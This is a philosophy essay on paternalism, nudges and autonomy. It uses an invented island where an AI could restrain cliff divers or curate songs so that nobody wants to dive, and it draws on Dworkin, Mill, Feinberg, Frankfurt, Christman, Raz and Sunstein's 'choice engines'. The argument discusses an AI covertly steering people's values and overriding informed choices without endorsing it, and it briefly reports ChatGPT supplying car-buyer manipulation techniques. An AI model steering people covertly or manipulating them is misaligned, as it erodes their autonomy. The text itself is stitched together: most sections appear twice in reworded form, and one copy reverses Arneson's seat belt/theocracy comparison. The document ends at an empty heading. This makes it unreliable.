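# Paternalism and soft control by advanced AI: preventing harm, steering culture and human autonomy

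## What paternalism, autonomy and cultural steering mean

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, for his or her own good. Familiar examples are a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor's decision to keep a diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers have mostly discussed paternalism by states, doctors and parents. An advanced AI raises the subject again because it could protect people in two very different ways. It could step in when someone is about to come to grave harm. A guardian AI does only this and does not aim to shape lives or culture. An AI could also change what people want and admire until the harm no longer tempts them. This would be a form of soft control, which is power over what people believe, want or do that works without force and without removing options. Some writers want an AI that guides people toward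 better choices, and others want only a guardian. Still others object that even a guardian would dominate the people it protects, because it could interfere with them at will.

An invented example helps to keep the cases apart. On an imaginary island, young adults dive from a high cliff into a narrow channel. Singers put the best divers into songs, and every few years a diver dies. An AI watches the cliff, and it also runs the service through which the islanders find most of their music and stories. It could do any of four things:

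- (a) stop someone who is pushing others off the cliff;
- (b) tell a diver that the tide is out;
- (c) physically stop an informed adult from diving;
- (d) choose which stories and songs spread, so that in thirty years nobody wants to dive.

Suppose that in case (d) every song is genuine, the AI deletes nothing, and anyone may still climb the cliff and jump.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

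Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for paternalism. An agent acts paternalistically toward a person if it interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Stopping the pusher is not paternalism. The AI interferes with the pusher's liberty without asking for consent, but it does so for the sake of the people at the edge. Telling a diver about the tide is not paternalism either, because it interferes with nothing. Dworkin takes the same view of warning labels on cigarette packets, which leave the smoker's liberty and autonomy unchanged. Holding back the informed diver is a clear case of paternalism because it meets all three conditions.

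John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason for treating the pusher and the diver differently. His harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to compel an adult only for the purpose of preventing harm to others. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* quotes his statement that the adult's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason.

An instruction to an AI to "prevent harm" is ambiguous for this reason. If it covers only harm that one person does to another, the AI stops the pusher and leaves the diver alone. If it also covers harm that people do to themselves, the AI holds the diver back too. Under both readings the AI should prevent murder, but only under the second should it stop people from risking their own lives in dangerous sports, so anyone who wants to build a guardian AI has to choose between them. Some cases involve both kinds of harm. If a badly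 judged dive could kill a swimmer in the channel, the AI has a reason to prevent it apart from the diver's own good, and Dworkin himself wonders whether the word "only" in his last condition is too strict for acts with more than one motive.

Mill allowed one kind of physical restraint. Suppose an official sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill argued that the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is possible but not certain, however, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so the official should warn him but not stop him by force. Mill made exceptions to this rule against force for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

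On the island, this lets the AI grab a diver who has not heard that the tide is out and hold her for about as long as it takes to tell her. Mill's exception for people too excited to reflect fully could apply much more widely than he probably intended. A twenty-year-old standing on the edge while the whole village sings below may well be in that state, and a sufficiently protective AI might conclude that divers hardly ever make a considered decision to dive.

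The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's hint into a distinction that most later writers use. Soft paternalism means intervening only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, as when someone grabs the diver who does not know about the tide. Hard paternalism means overriding an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good, as when someone restrains a diver who does know. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, but the distinction applies to any agent able to restrain people. His *Legal Paternalism* also describes an "extreme version" of the principle, in which the state guides people toward their own good whether they like it or not. This is close to the idea of an AI that improves people's lives as well as saving them.

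Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg considered a choice less voluntary if it involved coercion, a factual mistake that bears on the decision, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, or a lack of careful thought. He also held that the more grave and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be to deserve protection. An AI that followed Feinberg could ask a diver for better evidence that their decision is settled if the dive may kill them than if it may only bruise them.

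Feinberg would not allow the criminal law to go beyond that point, because he holds that the life a person risks belongs to that person alone. Arneson thinks that no such bar can be absolute. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every serious choice in life are both paternalistic, but the theocracy frustrates a person's interest in running her own life far more, and sometimes the interference is tiny and the good at stake enormous. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), a handbook chapter, criticises Feinberg's account of the distinction between hard and soft paternalism and considers several replacements, though it still treats some such distinction as crucial to most antipaternalist views.

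Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. A strong paternalist is also willing to interfere with the ends. If someone jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, the weak paternalist may restrain him, but if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only the strong paternalist may. Similarly, a diver who thinks the channel is deep at low tide is mistaken about means, but if a diver knows the odds and thinks a place in the songs is worth the risk, any mistake she is making is about ends.

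### Nudges

Some writers also use "soft paternalism" to mean nudging, which is different. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) define a nudge as any aspect of "choice architecture" (the way a choice is laid out) that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also take little effort or money to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. On the island, the AI might route the cliff path past a lower, safer ledge. Many divers would stop there, and the rest would walk another minute to the higher one.

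Thaler and Sunstein call such policies paternalistic because they aim to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". Dworkin replies that this is a much weaker idea of paternalism than the traditional one because it doesn't involve interference, and that "benevolence" would be nearly as good a word for it. He also observes that nudging influences the means people choose without changing their ends. For example, the lower ledge helps a diver who wants some glory but doesn't want to die for it.

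The songs leave every option open, as a nudge does, but unlike a nudge they influence the diver's ends and are hard to avoid. A walker can pass a ledge in a minute, but no one can easily avoid the stories of admirable lives that she grew up with.

Thaler and Sunstein also point out that a cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and every order affects what the children eat, so there is no neutral design. Similarly, a music service has to put some songs ahead of others, and over the years the order will affect what the island admires. This is a problem for anyone who wants the AI simply to keep out of it. Dworkin asks whether the children's choices would be any more autonomous if the cafeteria manager had arrived at the same layout at random, and the answer is not obvious.

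### Culture and cultural steering

Culture here means the shared practices, norms, stories and standards of admiration from which people draw their options and values. Cultural steering is acting to change a society's culture in a chosen direction. An unintended effect on culture is not steering, however large it is. If the AI recommended slow ballads because listeners tended to finish them, and the diving songs died out as a result, it would have changed the island's culture without steering it. In case (d), it is steering because it picks the songs in order to change the culture. This distinction depends only on the AI's aim, not on which kind of change does more damage.

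In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg tried to say which ways of changing a culture are fair. It is much harder to say what counts as subverting a society's morals than its laws, because morals have no known procedure for amending them. He tentatively proposed that citizens act legitimately when they dissent openly, give reasons for their views and live by their convictions, and illegitimately when they abandon argument and example for force and fraud. He thought it was clearly illegitimate for the state to use its power to shape moral belief when no harmful conduct was at issue.

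The AI's choice of songs falls somewhere between Feinberg's two groups of methods. It involves no force and, if every song is genuine, no obvious fraud, but it also gives the islanders no argument to answer. An islander who campaigned against the dive would have to give her reasons publicly, and her neighbours could tell her that she was wrong. Feinberg's remark about state power does not settle the matter either, even supposing that an AI with such reach is enough like a state. Diving mainly harms divers who accept the risk, so the ambiguity between harm to others and harm to oneself arises again.

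### Three accounts of autonomy

Autonomy is governing one's life by judgements and values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act, whereas autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move one to act. Restraining the diver takes away her freedom to act on a desire that may be entirely her own. The songs change what people desire while leaving them free to act. Whether that damages their autonomy depends on what makes a desire one's own, on which accounts differ.

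**Endorsing one's desires.** Harry Frankfurt's answer depends on how a person's desires fit together. People have first-order desires, such as the desire to dive, and second-order desires about which first-order desires to have. Frankfurt gave particular importance to wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves one to act. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving did not move him to act lacks the will he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that this is, strictly speaking, a theory of free will. Other philosophers then adopted it as a model of autonomy. Dworkin built a related account, which at first required a person to identify with her desires. He later required instead that she be able to ask whether she does.

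A woman born on the island after the AI began its work might, at twenty-five, have no wish to dive and be glad of it. Her desires would agree at both levels, and if she asked herself whether they were really hers, she would answer yes. If autonomy requires only that she endorse her desires, the AI has not harmed her autonomy.

It is harder to say this of a woman who was twenty when the AI began. She wanted to dive, and she wanted to remain the sort of person who would. At fifty she wants neither. She endorses her desires at both ages, but the AI has spent the years between undoing the ones she endorsed first. In a 1971 passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt says that a person may feel the lack of free will on realising that the agreement between her will and her higher desires is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". This woman's agreement is largely the AI's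 doing, but she feels no lack because she does not know this.

The usual objection to accounts of this type is that whatever led a person to want something may also have led her to approve of wanting it. Adding a third level of desire to check the second only moves the problem up a level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy reports that most replies add a condition on how the reflection came about, for example that nothing distorted it. It also credits Dworkin with the idea that self-rule includes independence from manipulation by others. If that is right, the verdict on the songs depends on whether choosing them is manipulation. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, but its definition is disputed.

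**Accepting how one's desires developed.** John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) makes the history of a desire part of the test for autonomy. It starts from the fact that other people and circumstances help to explain everyone's values. Influence alone therefore cannot destroy autonomy, or nobody would have any. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes Christman's conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

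To test this, we could show the islanders of year thirty a full record of the songs the AI promoted and its reason for promoting them, then ask whether they would have resisted had they known. Islanders who did not mind would be autonomous in their indifference to the cliff, while those who became furious and started looking for the old songs would not. So Christman's account does not condemn case (d) as a whole, because the verdict depends on the person. It also makes the AI's secrecy more suspicious than its aim, since people who know about a process can at least decide whether to resist it.

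The conditions are difficult to apply here for two reasons. First, they concern a desire and how it developed, but the AI has mainly produced the absence of a desire, so we have to apply them to something related, such as the islanders' new preference for a quiet life. The second, more serious problem is that the people judging the record use values that came from the process they are judging. The condition about self-reflection helps if the AI's selection left them less able to imagine why anyone ever dived, but it does not help much if they can imagine it and simply find it silly. The old songs would face the same test, since the earlier islanders were never asked whether they wanted to grow up with a desire to jump off a cliff.

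**Having options and independence.** Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), placed more weight on a person's circumstances. He argued that to be the author of her own life, a person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out fairly complex plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated the need for options with a man trapped in a pit, who has enough to eat but can decide only things like when to sleep, and a woman on a desert island, who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal and can think only of survival. Both make choices, but their options are too limited for them to direct much of their lives.

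A person can have adequate options without having any particular one. If the islanders can still become navigators, healers or musicians, they have plenty of options after the dive fades. The complaint would be stronger if the AI treated every risky or disreputable pursuit the same way. Raz also thought that many pursuits depend on shared social practices. Nobody can have a legal career in a society without law, for example. On that view, the islanders do lose an option. A person can still jump off the cliff in year thirty, but she cannot make *the dive*, because nobody would know what it was. The other worry comes from the condition of independence. Raz held that manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but perverts the way she forms preferences and adopts goals, which sounds uncomfortably like case (d). Whether it fits depends again on whether selecting true stories for a purpose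 is manipulation.

### Why choosing the songs fits the definition badly

Dworkin's first condition is that an act interferes with liberty or autonomy. The songs remove no option in the ordinary sense, since nobody guards the cliff or fines people for jumping, and the three accounts of autonomy disagree about whether the songs interfere with it. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that includes interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on liberty, and the songs come closer to meeting it. But every child grows up with some set of songs. It is not clear that the AI interferes with a girl's decisions by giving her one set, when her grandparents would have given her another and we would not have called that interference.

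Case (d) meets the condition about consent, which Dworkin takes to cover people who neither agree nor refuse because they are unaware of what is happening to them. In case (d) that is everyone, including people not yet born. But the condition is met rather too easily, because the same is true of anyone who has ever inherited a culture.

A larger problem is that the definition needs a particular person for the agent to act upon. The AI acts on an identifiable person when it holds back a diver, but when it chooses songs, it acts on the island's shared stories and reaches thousands of people who would never have gone near the cliff. A defender of the definition might call this impure paternalism, Dworkin's term for cases in which the people interfered with are a larger class than the people protected, as when a state stops manufacturers from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers. This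 reply is fair but limited, because smokers exist and want to smoke, whereas nobody on the island in year thirty can say which inhabitants the AI saved. They would have to know who would have wanted to dive in a culture that never developed.

The last difficulty concerns the person's own good, and it seems to me the deepest of all.

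## What paternalism, autonomy and cultural steering mean

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, for his or her own good. Examples include a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor's decision to keep a diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers have mostly discussed paternalism by states, doctors and parents. Advanced AI raises the subject again because it could protect people in two very different ways. It could step in when someone is about to come to grave harm. An AI that does only this, and does not aim to shape lives or culture, is a guardian AI. Or it could change what people want and admire until the harm no longer tempts them. That would be a form of soft control, which is power over what people believe, want or do, exercised without using force or removing options. Some writers want an AI that guides people toward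 better choices, and others want only a guardian. Still others object that even a guardian would dominate the people it protects, because it could interfere with them at will.

An invented example helps to keep the cases apart. On an imaginary island, young adults dive from a high cliff into a narrow channel. Singers put the best divers into songs, and every few years a diver dies. An AI watches the cliff, and it also runs the service through which the islanders find most of their music and stories. It could do any of four things:

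- (a) stop someone who is pushing others off the cliff;
- (b) tell a diver that the tide is out;
- (c) physically stop an informed adult from diving;
- (d) choose which stories and songs spread, so that in thirty years nobody wants to dive.

Suppose that in case (d) every song is genuine, the AI deletes nothing, and anyone may still climb the cliff and jump.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

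According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent acts paternalistically toward a person if it interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Stopping the pusher is not paternalism, because although the AI interferes with the pusher's liberty without asking for consent, it acts for the sake of the people at the edge. Telling a diver about the tide is not paternalism either, because it interferes with nothing. Dworkin takes the same view of warning labels on cigarette packets, which leave the smoker's liberty and autonomy unchanged. Holding back the informed diver meets all three conditions and is a clear case of paternalism.

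John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason for treating the pusher and the diver differently. His harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to compel an adult only for the purpose of preventing harm to others. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason (quoted in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*).

An instruction to an AI to "prevent harm" is ambiguous for this reason. It might cover only harm that one person does to another, in which case the AI stops the pusher and leaves the diver alone. It might also cover harm that people do to themselves, in which case the AI holds the diver back too. The AI would prevent murder under either reading but would interfere with dangerous sports only under the second, so anyone who wants to build a guardian AI has to choose between them. Some cases involve both kinds of harm. If a badly judged dive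 could also kill a swimmer in the channel, the AI has a reason to prevent it apart from the diver's own good, and Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in his definition is too strict for acts with more than one motive.

Mill did allow one kind of physical restraint. If an official sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. Mill argued that this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not want to fall in the river. If the danger is only a risk, however, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so the official should warn him but not stop him by force. Mill excepted children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly from this rule about only giving a warning.

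On the island, this lets the AI hold back a diver who has not heard that the tide is out, for about as long as it takes to tell her. The exception for excitement could cover many more cases than Mill probably meant it to. A twenty-year-old standing on the edge while the whole village sings below may well not have the full use of her powers of reflection, and a sufficiently protective AI might conclude that hardly any diver has properly considered her decision.

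The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's hint into a distinction that many later writers use. Soft paternalism means intervening only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, as in grabbing the diver who does not know about the tide. Hard paternalism means overriding an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good, as in restraining the diver who does know. Feinberg wrote mainly about criminal law, but the distinction applies to any agent able to restrain people. In *Legal Paternalism*, he describes an "extreme version" of the paternalist principle, under which the state would guide people toward their own good whether they like it or not. This is close to the idea of an AI that improves people's lives as well as saving them.

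Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg considered a choice less voluntary if it involved coercion, a factual mistake that bears on the decision, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, or a lack of careful thought. Feinberg also held that a choice must be more voluntary to deserve protection when the possible harm is grave and irreversible. An AI that followed him could ask for better evidence that a person's decision is settled when a dive may kill them than when it may bruise them.

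Feinberg would not let the criminal law go beyond that point, because he thinks the life a person risks belongs to that person alone. Arneson thinks that no such bar can be absolute. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every serious choice in life are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law frustrates a person's interest in running her own life far less, and sometimes the interference is tiny and the good at stake enormous. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), a handbook chapter, criticises Feinberg's way of distinguishing the two and considers several replacements, though it still treats some such distinction as crucial to most antipaternalist views.

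Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism, and the distinction applies to the songs. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist is also willing to interfere with the ends. If someone jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, the weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only the strong paternalist may. A diver who thinks the channel is deep at low tide is mistaken about means, but if she knows the odds and thinks a place in the songs is worth the risk, any mistake she is making is about ends.

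### Nudges

Some writers also use "soft paternalism" to mean nudging, which is different. Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, define a nudge as any aspect of the "choice architecture", or the way a choice is laid out, that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. On the island, the AI might route the cliff path past a lower and safer ledge. Many divers would stop there, and the rest would walk another minute to the higher one.

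Thaler and Sunstein call such policies paternalistic because they aim to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". Dworkin replies that this idea of paternalism is much weaker than the traditional one because it requires no interference, and that "benevolence" would be nearly as good a name for it. He also observes that nudging affects how people pursue their ends, not the ends themselves. For example, the lower ledge helps a diver who wants some glory but also wants to survive.

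Like a nudge, the songs leave every option open. But they influence the diver's goals, and they are harder to avoid than a ledge, which a walker can pass in a minute, because no one can easily avoid being influenced by the stories of admirable lives she grew up with.

Thaler and Sunstein also point out that a cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and every order affects what the students eat, so no design is neutral. This is a problem for anyone who wants the AI simply not to intervene. A music service also has to put some songs ahead of others, and over the years the order will affect what the island admires. Dworkin asks whether the students' choices would be any more autonomous if the cafeteria manager had arrived at the same layout at random, but he leaves the question open.

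### Culture and cultural steering

Culture here means the shared practices, norms, stories and standards of what is admirable from which people draw their options and values. Cultural steering means acting in order to change a society's culture in a chosen direction. An unintended effect on culture is not steering, however large it is. If the AI recommended slow ballads because listeners tended to finish them, and the diving songs died out as a result, it would have changed the island's culture without steering it. In case (d), the AI is steering because it picks the songs in order to change the culture. An accidental change could easily do more damage than a deliberate one.

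People often try to change each other's cultures, and some ways of doing so seem fair. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg tried to say which. It is much harder to say what counts as subverting a society's morals than its laws, because morals have no known procedure for amending them. Feinberg tentatively answered that a citizen acts legitimately when she dissents openly, argues and lives by her convictions, and illegitimately when she gives up argument and example for force and fraud. If that is right, he added, using state power to shape moral belief is clearly illegitimate where no harmful conduct is at issue.

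The AI's choice of songs is hard to classify. It involves no force, and if every song is genuine there is no obvious fraud, but the AI does not argue with anyone either. An islander who campaigned against the dive would have to explain why in public, and her neighbours could tell her she was wrong, whereas the AI gives them nothing to reply to. Feinberg's remark about state power does not settle the matter, even if an AI with such reach is enough like a state. Diving mainly harms divers who accept the risk, so the ambiguity between harm to others and harm to oneself returns.

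### Three accounts of autonomy

Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own judgements and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. Restraining the diver takes away her freedom to act on a desire that may be entirely her own. The songs change what people desire but leave them free to act. Whether this damages their autonomy depends on what makes a desire one's own.

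Harry Frankfurt's answer concerns how a person's desires fit together. People have first-order desires, such as the desire to dive, and second-order desires about which first-order desires to have. Frankfurt gave particular importance to wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves one to act. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving did not move him to do so lacks the will he wants to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that this is, strictly speaking, a theory of free will. Other philosophers then adopted it as a model of autonomy. Dworkin's related account at first required that a person identify with her desires. He later required instead that she be able to ask whether she does.

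Suppose a woman was born on the island after the AI began its work. At twenty-five she doesn't want to dive, and she is glad that she doesn't, so her desires agree at both levels. If she asks herself whether they are really hers, she will answer yes. If autonomy requires only that she endorse her desires, the AI has not undermined hers.

This is harder to say of a woman who was twenty when the AI began. She wanted to dive, and she wanted to remain the sort of person who would. At fifty she wants neither. She endorses her desires at both ages, but the AI has spent the intervening years undoing the ones she endorsed at twenty. In a 1971 passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that a person may feel the lack of free will on realising that the agreement between his will and his higher desires is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Her case is similar in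 that the agreement is largely the AI's doing, but she does not know this and so feels no lack.

The usual objection to accounts of this type is that whatever shaped a desire may also have shaped the person's approval of it. Someone can lead a person both to want a thing and to be pleased that she wants it. Adding a third level of desire to check the second doesn't solve the problem, because the third may have been shaped in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, most replies add a condition on how the reflection came about, for example that nothing distorted it. The entry also cites Dworkin for the idea that self-rule includes independence from manipulation by others. If so, the verdict on the songs depends on whether choosing them is manipulation. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses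 in it, but philosophers dispute how to define it.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends partly on how she came to have it. He starts from the fact that no one is self-made, so influence alone cannot destroy autonomy, or nobody would have any. Mele quotes Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

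We could imagine testing this by showing the islanders of year thirty a full record of the songs the AI promoted and its reason for promoting them, then asking whether they would have resisted had they known. Some might not mind, and their indifference to the cliff would then be autonomous. Others might be furious and start looking for the old songs, which would mean their indifference was not autonomous. So on Christman's account, case (d) has to be judged separately for each person.

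The conditions are not straightforward to apply, though, because they concern a desire and how it developed, and the AI has mainly produced the absence of one. They have to be applied to something related, such as the islanders' new preference for a quiet life. A more serious problem is that the people judging the record use values that came from the process they are judging. The condition about self-reflection helps if the AI's selection left them less able to imagine why anyone ever dived, but not much if they can imagine it and just find it silly. The same test would also have to be applied to the old songs, since nobody asked the earlier islanders whether they wished to grow up wanting to dive.

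Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), placed more weight on a person's circumstances. To be the author of her own life, a person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out fairly complex plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated the need for adequate options with two people who make choices but have little scope to direct their lives. A man in a pit has enough to eat but can decide only such things as when to sleep. A woman on a desert island is constantly hunted by a fierce animal, so she can think only of survival.

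An adequate range does not have to include any particular option. If the islanders can still become navigators, healers or musicians, or spend their lives drinking, they have an adequate range without the dive. The complaint would be stronger if the AI treated every risky or disreputable pursuit the same way. Raz also thought that many pursuits depend on shared social practices. For example, nobody can have a legal career in a society without law. On that view the islanders do lose an option. In year thirty a person can still jump off the cliff, but she cannot win a diver's honour, because nobody gives it any more. The condition of independence raises another worry. Raz held that manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but perverts the way she forms preferences and adopts goals, which sounds like case (d). Whether it fits depends again on whether selecting genuine songs for a purpose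 is manipulation.

### Why choosing the songs fits the definition badly

Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference with liberty or autonomy. The songs remove no option in the ordinary sense, since no one guards the cliff or fines people for jumping. Whether they interfere with autonomy depends on which account of autonomy one accepts. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that also counts interference with a person's decision-making, and the songs come closer to meeting it. But every child grows up with some set of songs. A girl's grandparents would have given her a different set, and few people would call that interference, so it is not clear that the AI interferes with her decisions by giving her its own.

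Dworkin's condition that the person has not consented is easily met in case (d). It covers people who neither agree nor refuse because they are unaware of what is happening to them, and here that is everyone, including people not yet born. The condition is perhaps too easy to meet, since the same is true of anyone who has ever inherited a culture.

The definition also requires the agent to act on a particular person. The AI does this when it holds back a diver, but when it chooses songs it acts on the stories the islanders share, and it reaches thousands of people who would never have gone near the cliff. A defender of the definition might call this impure paternalism, Dworkin's term for interfering with more people than one protects, as when a state protects smokers by stopping manufacturers from making cigarettes. The reply is fair up to a point, but smokers exist and want to smoke. In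 year thirty nobody on the island can say which inhabitants the AI saved, because that would require knowing who would have wanted to dive in a culture that never developed.

The hardest problem is judging whether the AI acted for the person's own good, because it changes the values anyone would use to judge that. By the standards of year one, a life with the dive in it is better than a long dull one, so the AI has made the islanders worse off, but by the standards of year thirty it has rescued them from a lethal fashion. Thaler and Sunstein's test is whether people are better off as they themselves judge it, and here the result in year one is the opposite of the result in year thirty.

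As Arneson reads Feinberg, later approval does not make an interference any less paternalistic. Young people may know that older smokers tend to regret having started, but their choice to smoke still stands if it is voluntary enough. By the same reasoning, the woman's gratitude at fifty cannot excuse the AI for overriding a choice she made at twenty. But this argument protects her only if the AI overrides one of her choices. Arneson takes the essence of paternalism to be overriding a person's own evaluation of where her good lies. In year one the AI overrides nobody, since any islander who wants to dive may dive, and by year thirty every islander evaluates the dive as the AI does.

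## The case for an AI that guides people toward better choices

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024), the Harvard law professor who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, describes an AI that would guide people, which he calls a choice engine. A person tells the engine something about herself and what she wants, and it returns a recommendation or a short list. She might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge. A simple engine could match her answers against what similar buyers tend to prefer. A large language model can make recommendations from a sentence of ordinary English. When Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it listed breeds that matched his tastes almost perfectly.

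The user does not have to describe herself. Many American employers already choose a retirement plan for workers based on the few things they know about them, and enrol them in it. Sunstein thinks it would be reasonable for an employer to use everything relevant it knows about each worker to enrol her in the plan most likely to improve her well-being, and to let her opt out.

He wants AI to do this mainly because people differ, while ordinary public policy treats them alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it, even though much of their purpose is to help the second group. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Some households will pay for a report on their energy use, while others will pay to avoid one. A policy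 can therefore improve choices on average and still do more harm than good, if it mostly influences people who already choose well and makes the rest feel ashamed. An engine could show a label only to the people it helps.

Sunstein is especially concerned with the harm people do to their future selves, which he calls internalities. One car might cost $800 more than another but save $8,000 over ten years. Many buyers would give the saving too little weight because it lies in the future, a tendency known as present bias. He cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues, which found that car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4 per cent, at only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Other studies find that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, and Sunstein admits the evidence is mixed. Where the bias is real, an engine could put the cheaper-to-run car at the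 top of the list, explain the ranking, and show the other cars to anyone who asked. It could also offer a second ranking that includes the damage from carbon emissions, for buyers who care about that.

How paternalistic an engine is depends on what it does when the user wants something other than what it recommends. An engine that only offers a menu may not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic one might make a worker who wants a high-fee retirement plan read some information, confirm that she is sure and click several times. A highly paternalistic engine would forbid the plan. Sunstein wants to keep a great deal of freedom of choice because people care about different things, but he treats that freedom as a presumption that large enough internalities could override. An early death is about as large as an internality can get, so the same reasoning could in principle justify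 closing the island's cliff.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) warns that a choice engine might have too little information about its user, share human biases, or serve a company that wants the user's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating buyers into choosing an expensive car, it supplied ten techniques along with some remarks about ethics. He therefore wants the law to police choice engines for deception, and perhaps to ban hidden fees and options that are plainly worse than others on offer. With such safeguards, he thinks choice engines could respect autonomy and dignity and even make life "more free".

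### What "as judged by themselves" can settle

Sunstein keeps this guidance respectful by requiring, as *Nudge* does, that it leave people better off by their own judgment. This standard limits what a paternalist may do, but he does not use it to deny that nudging is paternalistic. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her pick the destination.

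Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, uses invented people to examine nudges. Edna, a professor, wants to join her university's retirement plan but has never got round to it, and she is glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but cannot stop, until the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits. Ted struggles with self-control and Edna has only put off some paperwork, but both wanted the result before the nudge as well as after it, so both nudges meet the standard of making people better off by their own judgment.

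The economist Robert Sugden doubted that people commonly admit to problems like Ted's. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. He calls this a preliminary test, which is fair because his question began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, and telling people what others do or think is a standard nudge.

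Mary is a harder case. She prefers whichever health plan she starts out in, whether it is a cheap one with limited coverage or an expensive one with fuller coverage, so the designer cannot use the standard to choose between them. Sunstein concedes that the designer must then ask directly which plan is better for her, or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. The standard would still rule out a nudge that left Mary unhappy. But Sunstein admits that it is not entirely comforting if a nudge can meet the standard by changing what people like, and he recalls the end of *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

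The islanders are in Mary's position, because their verdict on the dive depends on which songs they grew up with. Most people who consult an engine now and then about cars will be like Edna, who has an aim and needs help reaching it. If a person has used the same engine since childhood to find her friends, her music and her career, it will have helped produce more of her aims, and her approval will be weaker evidence that it has served her well.

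*Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay replying to Sunstein, finds a similar difficulty even in small choices. The engine steers a person toward what she would choose if she were well informed and free of bias. But someone has to judge whether her late-night eating is a failure of self-control or a pleasure she values, and in practice the engine does. If she follows its advice for years, her wants may come to match its model of her, and she will feel that she is finally getting what she really wanted. Doctors and friends also make such judgements, but a friend does not usually advise on everything, and other friends may disagree.

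### Who decides what flourishing is

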